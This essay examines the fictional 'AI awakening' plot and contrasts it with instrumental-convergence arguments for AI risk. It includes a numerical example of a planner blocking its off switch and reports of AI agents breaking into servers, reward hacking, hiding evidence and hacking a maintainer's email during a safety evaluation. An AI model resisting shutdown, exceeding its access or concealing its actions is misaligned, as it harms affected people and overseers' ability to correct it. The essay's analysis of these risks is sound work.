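# The AI awakening story and how people judge the danger of AI

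## What the awakening story says and what it bundles together

In an awakening story, a machine becomes dangerous because it becomes conscious or self-aware. Writers and film-makers have told such stories for about a century, and journalists borrow them to explain how artificial intelligence might threaten people. Perhaps the best-known version is a few lines of dialogue in James Cameron's 1991 film *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a killing machine from the future that the human resistance has reprogrammed to protect Sarah Connor's son. He tells her how Skynet, an American military computer network, came to start a nuclear war.

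Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, he explains, and the armed forces remove human decisions from strategic defense. "Skynet begins to learn at a geometric rate," he says, and twenty-five days later "it becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time." The operators panic and "try to pull the plug." Connor finishes for him: "Skynet fights back." It launches missiles at Russia, counting on the Russian counterstrike to kill its enemies at home, and three billion people die.

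The speech goes by quickly, and it contains four separate claims:

1. The machine becomes very capable. (It learns at a geometric rate.)
2. It becomes conscious. (This is what happens at 2:14 a.m.)
3. Consciousness gives it a will of its own. (A system that ran the country's defenses now refuses to let anyone switch it off.)
4. That will is hostile to people. (The missiles fly.)

The dialogue specifies the date and minute of the awakening. It doesn't explain why faster learning would produce awareness, and it barely explains why awareness would make a defense system attack the people it defends. Critics still argue about Skynet's motives, and the blogger skluug sees only self-preservation in them.

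Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching around 200 million positions a second. It was capable, but almost nobody thinks it was conscious. People can also be conscious without much of a will, as when someone dozing in the sun feels the warmth but intends nothing. And a cat has feelings and a will of its own but is no threat to the human race.

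Deep Blue also doesn't fit the order of the list, because it pursued an outcome effectively without awakening first. Harm doesn't require hostility either, since a driver can run over a hedgehog without any ill will toward it. Researchers who worry about AI start from distinctions like these.

The bundling affects how people estimate the danger. A person might treat the four claims as a chain, with each depending on the one before, and give machines a one in ten chance of ever being conscious. That person cannot consistently put the chance of disaster above one in ten, however capable the machines become. If a chatbot then talks movingly about its feelings and convinces the person that it is conscious, their estimate should jump, even though the chatbot's abilities have not changed. Both inferences are sound if the danger depends on consciousness. If it does not, the first wrongly limits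 the estimate and the second wrongly raises it.

The claims are easy to group together because humans have both intelligence and experience. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth's warning against assuming that the two go together in machines just because they do in humans. People often make that assumption anyway in ordinary usage. In its plot summary of *Terminator 2*, the film-reference site Filmsite explains "self-aware" as "sentient", as if the two words meant the same thing.

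*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a scholarly work on evaluating generative AI, also treats the lines between superintelligence, artificial consciousness and artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) as fluid. It ties all three to fears of "potential malevolent or non-human aligned AGIs", and it attributes to AGI's advocates the view that artificial consciousness is so plainly near that the threat to humanity needs attention now. Some of the people who worry most would reject that description. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers on AI risk have said into chains of reasoning. On the pessimistic side, four speakers argued that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, and four described a hostile uprising. These numbers are tiny, but they show that both ideas circulate among people who expect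 the worst.

### What the words mean

*Consciousness* means having subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be the system. When someone touches a hot stove, a reflex pulls the hand back, but the pain they feel is a conscious experience. Whether any AI system is conscious is an open question, and *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of AI alignment, explains why it is unusually hard to settle. People can credit other creatures with experience partly because they share an evolutionary history and similar nervous systems with them. A language model, which is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then to answer questions or carry out tasks, shares neither with us. People can still compare its functions with those of conscious creatures, but many philosophers deny that having the right functions is enough for consciousness. The paper argues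 that a broadly accepted answer is unlikely to come soon and that alignment work has to go ahead without one.

*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) dissents, arguing that consciousness does matter to safety. Its argument draws on a puzzle in utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Philosophers have long imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more well-being out of every resource than anyone else that maximizing well-being would mean giving it everything. An AI system that believed itself conscious might see itself as a utility monster and conclude that it ought to favor AI in all circumstances, even if that meant killing all humans. A system with good grounds for thinking itself non-conscious would not reason that way. The argument is ingenious, but the danger in it comes from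 the system's belief that it is conscious, and a system could presumably act on that belief whether or not it felt anything. The paper grants that alignment problems would remain even if all machines were provably non-conscious.

*Self-awareness* has two meanings that are easily confused. In fiction it usually means consciousness plus a will of one's own, which Skynet acquires overnight. In research it means a system's ability to represent facts about itself. A phone that displays its remaining battery charge has a little of this ability, and people don't consider it dangerous. A headline saying that an AI system has shown self-awareness may therefore be accurate in the research sense while most readers understand it in the fictional sense.

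Researchers often prefer a narrower term, *situational awareness*, which means a model's usable knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how researchers study it only through behavior, by testing whether a model can correctly name itself and its maker, whether it can tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and whether it adjusts what it does accordingly. None of this implies that the model has experiences. Situational awareness matters to safety because researchers test models by staging a situation and watching whether the model behaves harmfully. A model that recognizes the staging could behave well during the test and differently afterwards, even if it had no inner life.

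A system is *goal-directed* if it chooses actions because they lead to some outcome, whether or not it feels anything. The chess computer Deep Blue was goal-directed in this sense. The "will" in the awakening story also implies that the machine acquired its own aims by waking up, and that these replaced the ones its builders gave it.

*Misalignment* is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Suppose a company rewards a cleaning robot for seeing no dirt, and the robot learns to cover its camera. The robot is misaligned, but it bears the company no ill will. Its makers caused the problem by rewarding the wrong thing. A machine that hated people would also be misaligned, but hatred is an unusual special case.

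*AI catastrophe* means mass death or permanent loss of human control caused by AI systems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that people on both sides of the debate use terms for these risks loosely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who takes the danger seriously, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Joy Buolamwini, who criticizes the focus on existential risk, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them. The paper proposes reserving "existential risk" mainly for human extinction. AI catastrophe is broader because it also includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

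The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses *loss of control* for situations where nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, any longer and people could regain control only at enormous cost or not at all. If regaining control is possible but very costly, the loss is not permanent, and it amounts to an AI catastrophe only if great numbers of people die in the process. If regaining control is impossible, the loss is permanent, though *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that extinction need not follow. People might instead live on at the margins indefinitely.

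*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that AI systems may actively undermine human control in pursuit of their own goals, or people may passively cede it. Nothing in Skynet's counterattack corresponds to passively ceding control, but the film begins with something like it, when the armed forces remove human decisions from strategic defense. Neither definition mentions consciousness.

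### Why the plot matters in 2026

Few governments had reason to define loss of control for most of the time since *Terminator 2* came out, but now they do. Bengio chaired the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The report examines three conditions that would all have to hold for loss of control to occur: AI systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and deployment in places that give them the opportunity. In February 2026 it concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at the level loss of control would require, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss is.

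The Singapore document, which followed in August, reports that AI systems already use their limited ability to undermine control in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about particular capabilities, but not as proof that any current system could bring about a full loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both oblige developers to assess and reduce loss-of-control risks.

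Policy circles still often regard loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026). The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence over social and economic decisions. If it did, no one could identify the exact moment it happened.

Newspapers still invoke Skynet. In July 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, the Associated Press ran a long article comparing the incident to Skynet. ABC News published it as *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026). The article offers "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for July 22. It describes technology in the films as advancing until it becomes "self-aware, strategic and highly problematic for humanity", which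 is most of the awakening story, but it also says that the films' Skynet is not at hand. The Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News reprinted the article as *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*, a headline that omits this caveat.

Other coverage that autumn shows that the Terminator reference is now used for two different worries, armed robots and a system that escapes human control. In the United States, Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported for Scripps News that people inside the AI industry think the technology could exterminate humanity within the decade. In Denmark, Andersen (2026), in *AI-chefer slog alarm om menneskeheden*, wrote for the daily B.T. about a warning from AI executives. A line above the article asked whether a Terminator scenario was about to arrive, and the illustration showed robots at war.

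The same few images stand for a plot, a class of weapons and a risk that governments have started to regulate, and this overlap may affect how people judge the danger. How did the plot take shape, and what do researchers argue when they leave the awakening out? Does a warning's likeness to a film count against it? What happens when reporters present a chatbot's words, or a model's behavior in a safety test, as the first signs of a mind, and why should a machine that seems to have a mind frighten people? It takes measurement to find out how much such stories shift public opinion or policy, and whether attempts to correct them work. In some fiction no machine wakes up, and that fiction may or may not explain the danger better. Language models also learn from text that includes all these stories, so researchers have begun to ask whether the training makes the models behave more like the machines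 in those stories.

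## How the plot works, from R.U.R. to Skynet

Writers had been producing versions of the Skynet plot for more than a century before *Terminator 2*, and these did not always include all four of its claims. In several of the best-known works, the machine never becomes conscious or has been conscious all along. When it kills people, its reason is often much narrower than hatred of them.

### Butler's machines and Capek's Robots

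Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) is about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. In *The Book of the Machines*, the first of three chapters on the subject, the treatise's writer warns that machines having little consciousness now is "no security" against their becoming conscious one day, since a mollusc doesn't have much either. He can't find a point where consciousness begins. When a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots toward the window, he asks, what is that if not consciousness? He fears no existing machine, but he is alarmed by how fast machines are changing compared with plants and animals.

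This leaves no room for a sudden awakening like Skynet's, and his argument doesn't need one. In the next chapter, *The Machines*, he writes that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master." He argues that people already depend on machines so heavily that they would die out within six weeks if they lost them all, along with the knowledge of how to make more. In his account, the machines don't resent people for scrapping them, as long as people build better ones.

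Some of his compatriots expect to end up as the machines' well-fed domestic animals, and they don't mind, since the change will be too gradual for anyone to fight over. At the end of *The Machines* he recoils from this and proposes destroying three hundred years' worth of inventions. He also answers the objection that a steam engine has no will of its own by arguing that nothing does, including the engine driver. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this, but the danger he describes is much closer to people passively ceding control than to Skynet's counterattack.

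The awakening story proper appears in Karel Capek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labor. Capek's Robots are artificial people of flesh and bone, and a factory sells them by the million as workers and soldiers. Helena, the wife of the factory's manager, can't bear the "cruel strangeness" between Robots and people, so she asks a scientist named Gall to give the Robots souls. Gall says he can make only physical changes. He secretly alters a few hundred Robots, mainly in what he calls their irritability.

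One of the more advanced Robots, Radius, smashes the statues in the drawing room. Gall pricks Radius's hand with a needle, threatens him with the stamping mill and finds that his heart flutters like a human one. Radius tells Helena that he doesn't want a master and wants to be master over people. Soon the Robots issue a manifesto ordering Robots to kill every human being and then promptly return to work. As they surround the house, Gall confesses that the Robots have "ceased to be machines", that they know they are superior and that they hate everything human.

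This contains all four claims, seventy-one years before *Terminator 2*, but not all the other characters accept it as an explanation. Busman, who keeps the firm's accounts, calculates that Gall altered about one Robot in a million and concludes that the change didn't matter. He blames "the number" of Robots, because customers kept ordering them and the factory kept making them until Robots outnumbered people by at least a thousand to one. Alquist, the builder, blames the shareholders' hunger for dividends.

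The play gives both men some support. Governments have already armed the Robots and used them in wars. Before the revolt reaches the island, Helena reads in a newspaper that Robot soldiers have killed more than seven hundred thousand citizens, evidently on their commander's orders. The Robots did not need to awaken to do this. Women have also stopped having children, so humanity is dying out even without the revolt.

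Alquist, the last man alive, later asks the Robots why they destroyed everyone. Radius answers that slaughter and domination are necessary if you want to be human beings, and tells him to read history. On this account the Robots became murderous by becoming like us, which Helena had expected to make them kinder.

Capek wrote a second awakening, in which the Robot doesn't kill anyone. Gall has made a beautiful Robot who looks like Helena and drifts about as if in a dream. As he watches her, he sometimes thinks, "If you were to wake up only for a moment you would kill me." When she wakes up in the epilogue, she admires the sunrise, becomes attached to another Robot and offers to die in his place.

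### What wakes, and why it kills

Later writers kept some parts of this plot and dropped others. The table covers nine well-known accounts.

| Work | What starts the trouble | Does the machine wake? | Its reason for harming people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1960s) | Satellites join the world's telephone networks | Yes, at a stated minute | None; it behaves like a baby |
| *Colossus* (novel 1966, film 1970) | The United States hands its missiles to a computer | No; it is abler than its makers expected | To prevent war, as they intended |
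| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Three powers build computers to run a world war | Yes | Hatred |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | The crew plan to disconnect HAL | No; HAL calls itself conscious from the start | To protect the mission and itself |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | A defense network "got smart" | Nobody mentions it | It saw all people as a threat |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Operators try to shut Skynet down | Yes, at 2:14 a.m. | It fights back |
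| *The Matrix* (1999) | A war whose beginning nobody remembers | People created a "singular consciousness" | Unknown at first; later, a need for energy |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | A robot's maker means to replace her | The characters are trying to find out | To escape |
| *Mission: Impossible* (2023 and 2025) | A cyberweapon slips its makers' control | Characters call it self-aware | To survive and take control |

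In Arthur C. Clarke's telephone story, Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth" and *Terminator 2*, the machine wakes at a definite moment before it does harm. In other stories, that moment is missing, vague or long past.

Arthur C. Clarke's story is the purest case of the awakening plot. At 0150 GMT on December 1, 1975, every telephone in the world rings. A group of engineers work out that the linked exchanges have become something like a brain, and that the ringing was its first cry. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes the journalist John Markoff's description of the network as one that "spontaneously acts like a newborn baby" while it takes over financial, transportation and military systems. The result is disastrous, but the network isn't hostile.

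Ellison added hostility to the plot. His computer, AM, began as three machines that the United States, Russia and China built during the Cold War. According to LitCharts' study guide to *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, the conflict grew into a third world war and the computers linked themselves into one. A survivor explains that "one day AM woke up and knew who he was". AM then killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

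AM is motivated by hatred. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* reproduces a speech in which AM boasts of its 387.44 million miles of printed circuits and says that if the word "hate" were engraved on every tiny fraction of that length, it would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels for humans. In Ellison's story, AM hates people because they gave it a mind with nothing to do except wage war, and it can never leave its own machinery. People who remember science fiction's evil computer as simply hating humans are remembering AM fairly accurately.

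HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001*, also kills people but has no awakening, though it is often grouped with machines that do. Early in the film, HAL is a pleasant colleague who plays chess. It tells a television interviewer that it is putting itself to the fullest possible use, which is all any "conscious entity" can hope to do. When the interviewer asks the astronaut Dave Bowman whether HAL has real feelings, Bowman says he doesn't think anyone can truthfully answer that.

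HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be working, and Bowman and his crewmate Frank Poole discuss disconnecting HAL if it proves unreliable. HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole and three hibernating crew members, then refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize and that he and Poole were planning to disconnect it. HAL had also been under orders to hide the mission's real purpose from the two men. In the novel that Clarke wrote alongside the film, this conflict between honesty and secrecy is what unbalances HAL. Clarke adds that HAL thinks disconnection is death because it has never slept and so doesn't know that one can wake again.

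HAL's builders gave it a mission to carry out and a secret to keep, and the crew were about to stop it from doing either. HAL may also fear for itself, and it tells Bowman that it is afraid as he removes its memory. The killings make sense whether a viewer takes that fear as real or as something its programmers put in.

The story of Colossus depends even less on the machine having an inner life. In the film of D. F. Jones's novel, the American government seals a computer inside a mountain and gives it control of the nuclear arsenal, so that no panicking human can start a war. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then announces that it will permit no war, which is the purpose its designers gave it. But it enforces peace in a way they would never have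 accepted, by making humanity choose between living under its rule and dying.

### The two Skynets

The first film, *The Terminator*, has its own speech about how the war began, though the one in *Terminator 2* is more familiar. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, tells Sarah Connor about defense network computers that were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". He has heard that the system got smart, "a new order of intelligence". It then saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Reese doesn't mention self-awareness or an attempt to pull the plug. He grew up after the war, and he presents part of his account as hearsay with the words "they say".

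The second film changes the motive as well as the trigger. Reese's Skynet judges the whole human species and strikes first, while the Skynet of *Terminator 2* responds to its operators' attempt to shut it down. One could reconcile the two versions, since a machine whose operators have just tried to kill it has some reason to regard people as a threat. But the first version could happen without any shutdown attempt, and in the second, calmer operators might have avoided the war. In the third film, from 2003, the military orders Skynet to remove a computer virus without realizing that the virus is Skynet.

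None of the three versions requires Skynet to hate anyone. The Terminators may give viewers the idea that it hates people. They have red eyes and metal skulls that seem to grin, and they walk over human bones. A viewer sees them for most of two hours and hears about Skynet's reasons for perhaps thirty seconds.

Memory of the plot can also err in the opposite direction. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a language model to recall what machines do in well-known science fiction. The model gave Skynet a nobler motive than either film does. In its version, Skynet denies any malice and launches its missiles out of an "imperative to preserve life on this planet". The researchers point out that this is wrong, because Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself.

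Since *Terminator 2*, film-makers have generally taken machine consciousness for granted or made it the puzzle of the film. In the Wachowskis' *The Matrix*, the rebel leader Morpheus explains that people celebrated when they created AI. He doesn't know which side started the war that followed, but he knows that people darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines now farm human bodies for energy. An animated prequel, *The Second Renaissance* (2003), shows how the war started. A robot kills the owner who meant to scrap it, and human governments later attack the machines' own country.

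In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*, a programmer named Caleb spends a week judging whether Ava, a robot built by his employer Nathan, is conscious. Nathan later tells him that the real test was whether Ava could escape, which she could do only by winning Caleb's help. She succeeds, kills Nathan and leaves Caleb locked in the house. Before this, she asks Nathan how it feels to have made something that hates him. But Nathan had set her the problem of escaping, and a machine with no feelings could have solved it in the same way.

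The Entity, the villain of the two latest *Mission: Impossible* films, is a recent version of the plot. It starts as a cyberweapon and spreads through the world's networks, where it falsifies what people see and hear. In the second film, it tries to take control of nuclear arsenals. Officials describe it as self-aware, but only in a few words of dialogue that both films could drop with some rewriting. Most of the action comes from its skill at deceiving people.

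### What waking does for a storyteller

Many of these plots would work without an awakening, but writers probably keep including one partly because it gives the story a single moment of change that the characters can witness. Butler's gradual bondage takes three chapters of argument and contains hardly any events. In Clarke's story, by contrast, the telephones all ring in the same minute, and Cameron's operators see what has happened and try to pull the plug.

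The awakening story also supplies a villain whose motives an audience understands immediately, because people know what it is to fear death or resent a master. Radius explains himself in a few lines, and HAL's pleading has moved audiences for more than fifty years. Colossus is harder to dramatize because its only goals are those of its designers.

The awakened machine also fits a much older kind of story, in which someone makes a living thing and suffers for it. *Manacle Forged Minds*, a 1974 essay that pairs AM with HAL, compares the attempt to build an electronic mind to Faust's bargain. On this reading, anyone who creates a mind equal to their own claims the status of God and must accept the risks that come with it. The fault then lies in making a mind at all, which is a more dramatic offense than an engineer writing down the wrong objective.

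In the *Terminator* films, Skynet thinks in microseconds and commands a nuclear arsenal, yet it loses a ground war to people with rifles. As a last resort, it sends a single robot back in time to kill Sarah Connor, the future mother of the resistance's leader. This works on screen because a hostile Skynet is an enemy commander, with troops the heroes can shoot and a headquarters they can storm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called the general problem a "good-story bias". He argued that films rarely show humanity dying suddenly, without warning or a struggle, because that would make a poor film.

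Not every awakening leads to a fair fight, though, or even creates an enemy. AM wins completely, and the most its victims can do is let one of them kill the others out of mercy. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a lunar computer wakes up after its operators have added enough hardware, befriends its repairman and helps the Moon's colonists win their freedom. But an awakening is a quick way for a film-maker to set up a villain and a battle. Judging only from the stories, that may explain the plot's popularity better than any shared belief about how computers work.

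### The wider pattern, and an attempt to count it

An uprising is only one of the things people fear in stories about AI. The scholars Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted what they found into four pairs. Each hope has a fear attached:

- People hope for much longer lives, and fear losing their humanity in the process.
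- They hope for a life free of work, and fear becoming obsolete.
- They hope that machines will fulfill their desires, and fear that humans will no longer need one another.
- They hope for power over others, and fear that the machines providing it will turn on them.

In Cave and Dihal's account, control decides whether people get the hope or the fear in each pair. *R.U.R.* fits this well. The factory's manager wants to free everyone from labor, but people become superfluous. Governments want invincible soldiers, but the soldiers revolt. Someone who remembers only the revolt remembers one of the four fears and forgets the hope that led to it. Butler's treatise is almost entirely about another of the fears, obsolescence. The four pairs classify the stories by theme, but they don't show how often fictional machines turn on people or why.

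*SciFi-Benchmark* comes closer to counting how often fictional machines act as people would want. Sermanet and colleagues had a language model list films, television series, novels and scientific books in which a machine makes an ethical or unethical decision, which produced 824 entries. For each entry, the model recalled the important moments, described the machine's situation and choice, and wrote better and worse alternatives. The full set has 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers. For a small portion of the answers, people judged whether they would want a machine to make that decision. The fictional machines' decisions matched those judgments 21.2 percent of the time. A current language model choosing among the same options matched them 79.4 percent of the time, or 95.8 percent when the researchers also gave it a written set of rules derived from the stories.

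The 21.2 percent figure covers at most 51 fictional decisions, because people labeled answers to only 51 of the questions and each question contains one decision by the original machine. Those decisions are not a random sample of what machines do in science fiction. The model picked moments of moral difficulty, so it would be unlikely to include HAL's polite conversation or his games of chess, and writers tend to build morally difficult moments around somebody behaving badly.

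The answers also come from the model's memory, not from the books and scripts themselves, and Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that some scenes may be inaccurate, as with Skynet. They argue that this hardly matters for the dataset's purpose, which is to test how well AI models choose, but it matters more when the figure is used as evidence about fiction.

The percentage measures only whether people approved of a decision, not why the machine made it, how many people died, or whether the machine had woken up beforehand. AM's torture and Colossus's peacekeeping could both count as bad decisions, and the score would not show that AM hates people while Colossus follows its instructions. The 824 entries even include Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, for its imaginary AI that makes paperclips and might turn human beings into more of them. That AI isn't angry with anyone, and it wouldn't need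 to be awake to do this.

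## The argument for AI danger that needs no awakening

Bostrom's imaginary paperclip-maker illustrates an argument that goes back at least to 1960. That year the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that before we use machines we can't easily interrupt, we should make certain that the aim we give them is "the purpose which we really desire." The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this warning in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). He later developed the essay's ideas in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

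Two earlier papers did much to turn Wiener's worry into an argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described things that almost any advanced AI system would tend to do, such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separated the question of how intelligent a system is from the question of what it pursues. Together with Russell's essay, they give an argument in four steps:

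1. AI systems become very good at choosing actions that bring about an outcome.
2. The outcome a system pursues may differ from the one its makers meant.
3. For a wide range of outcomes, the system is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, keeps its goal and gains resources.
4. If the system is capable enough to act on those reasons, people may be unable to correct it.

The argument starts with the same claim as Skynet's story. In the film, the machine then wakes up, whereas in the argument the people who build it get something wrong. None of the argument's steps involves experience or hatred.

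### How a capable system ends up with the wrong goal

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of this skill could be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a system that plans brilliantly could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

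Bostrom argues that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity might still not notice that counting sand is pointless or that killing people is wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who plans his life sensibly except that he doesn't mind any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. This may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning his life around it. In the same way, a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever it takes to grasp moral facts, if there are any.

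The thesis is only that such combinations are possible. Training provides better evidence of how often developers would produce one by accident. Developers mostly don't write a goal into today's AI systems. They reward certain behavior and hope the system has learned what they had in mind.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases in which an AI system hadn't learned what its makers intended. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital took the picture. Both gave the right outputs in training, so their makers had no reason to suspect a problem until conditions changed.

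### Why so many goals give the same reasons

Omohundro's favorite example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to his friends, while adults in his audiences had stood up red-faced and screamed. Some critics reject the idea that machines would have such drives, as in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018).

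By "drives," Omohundro meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted," but Bostrom points out that the word suggests a felt urge, which willpower might sometimes resist. He compares the machine's situation to filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to file, but people do it because the trouble that follows from not filing would get in the way of almost everything else they want. A machine can likewise have a reason to stay switched on because being switched off would get in the way of its goals.

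Bostrom's name for the general pattern is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that very different goals give reasons for the same means. He lists five such means:

- staying in existence
- keeping the same final goal
- becoming better at reasoning
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

A system that aims to calculate digits of pi can expect to calculate fewer if someone changes its aim, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thinks keeping the same goal could matter more to software than survival does, because a program can copy itself, and a copy with the same goal will do just as well. This could also lead a system to resist correction, since correcting it may mean changing its goal.

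A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bostrom imagines a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again, as long as checking has no downside and no other action looks better.

Other reasons can outweigh these, though. Bostrom says that a system may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if it has no easy way to turn them into something useful, or if its rivals have already secured them. Self-preservation helps a system only if its goal extends into the future, so a program whose only goal is to answer one question in the next second gains nothing from existing next week.

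skluug argues that Skynet is itself a case of instrumental convergence, because both of the first two *Terminator* films explain its attack by the threat that people pose to it. That seems right about the motive, but it leaves the awakening with nothing to do. A defense network that had never become conscious would still be unable to defend anything once its operators had pulled the plug.

### The off switch in numbers

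Suppose a planning program scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it doesn't, and it always picks the plan with the highest expected score. There is a 20 percent chance somebody will switch it off before it finishes, and otherwise it will succeed. It can block the switch, but doing so adds a 1 percent risk the task will fail.

The planner blocks the switch because its expected score is 0.99 if it does and 0.80 if it leaves the switch alone.

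The planner blocks the shutdown whenever blocking is less likely to ruin the task than the shutdown is. If the chance of a shutdown were only half a percent, leaving the switch alone would score 0.995, and the planner would do that. The calculation includes no fear of death and no points for surviving.

An obvious fix is to also give the planner a score of 1 for being shut down. The table shows the results with that score and with a score slightly below 1.

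| Plan | Shutdown scores 0 | Shutdown scores 1 | Shutdown scores 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and leave the switch alone | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.994 |
| Work and block the switch | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switch itself off at once | 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

When shutdown scores 1, the planner no longer has a reason to resist it, but it also has no reason to work, because switching itself off immediately scores as well as finishing the task. If the task had any chance of failing for reasons other than shutdown, switching off would be the better plan.

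A score of 0.97 produces the behavior the makers want, but they have little room for error, because the score for shutdown in this example has to lie between 0.95 and 1. If blocking the switch added a risk of only 0.1 percent, the score would have to lie between 0.995 and 1. The range shrinks as the planner gets better at blocking the switch safely, and a very capable system would presumably be good at that.

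Russell's own example is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee, which gives it a strong incentive to disable its off switch. His remedy is to build robots that aim to satisfy human values instead of a fixed goal, start out uncertain what those values are, and learn about them by watching what people choose. When somebody reaches for the off switch, such a robot has evidence that it is about to do something people don't want.

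Suppose the planner's 20 percent is now the chance that its task would do harm, which scores −1, and that the person presses the switch in exactly those cases, which scores 0. The planner's expected score is 0.80 if it leaves the switch alone and at most 0.60 (0.80 minus 0.20) if it blocks the switch, so it keeps working and leaves the switch alone.

This result holds only if the planner is unsure whether its task is harmful and the person presses the switch at the right times. The original problem would return if the planner were certain its task was good, or if it expected people to press the switch at random. Russell accepts that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and that machines would have to learn from them anyway. In 2016 he thought there were probably decades left to plan for superintelligent machines.

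### What training rewards in 2026

In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots," and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. There is no record of past takeovers to check that estimate against, so it is best read as the judgment of someone who knows the technology well. The definition is clear,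 however, and it includes goals and power but not consciousness.

His explanation of how things might go wrong is a version of the second step. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), published in Forbes Australia, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, regard training on human ratings as a temporary fix. They argue that it gives a model an incentive to score well, which isn't the same as teaching it to help people. Hinton summed this up by saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things, which is close to the orthogonality thesis.

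Researchers have long known that the score an AI system is trained to maximize can differ from what its designers intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played a boat-racing game. The agent kept circling and hitting the same targets because that earned more points than finishing the race.

Christiano's recent example is more worrying. According to Field, he described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable, and hacked the maintainer's email. The agent's actions can be explained by the maintainer being an obstacle to its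 task, without assuming it held a grudge.

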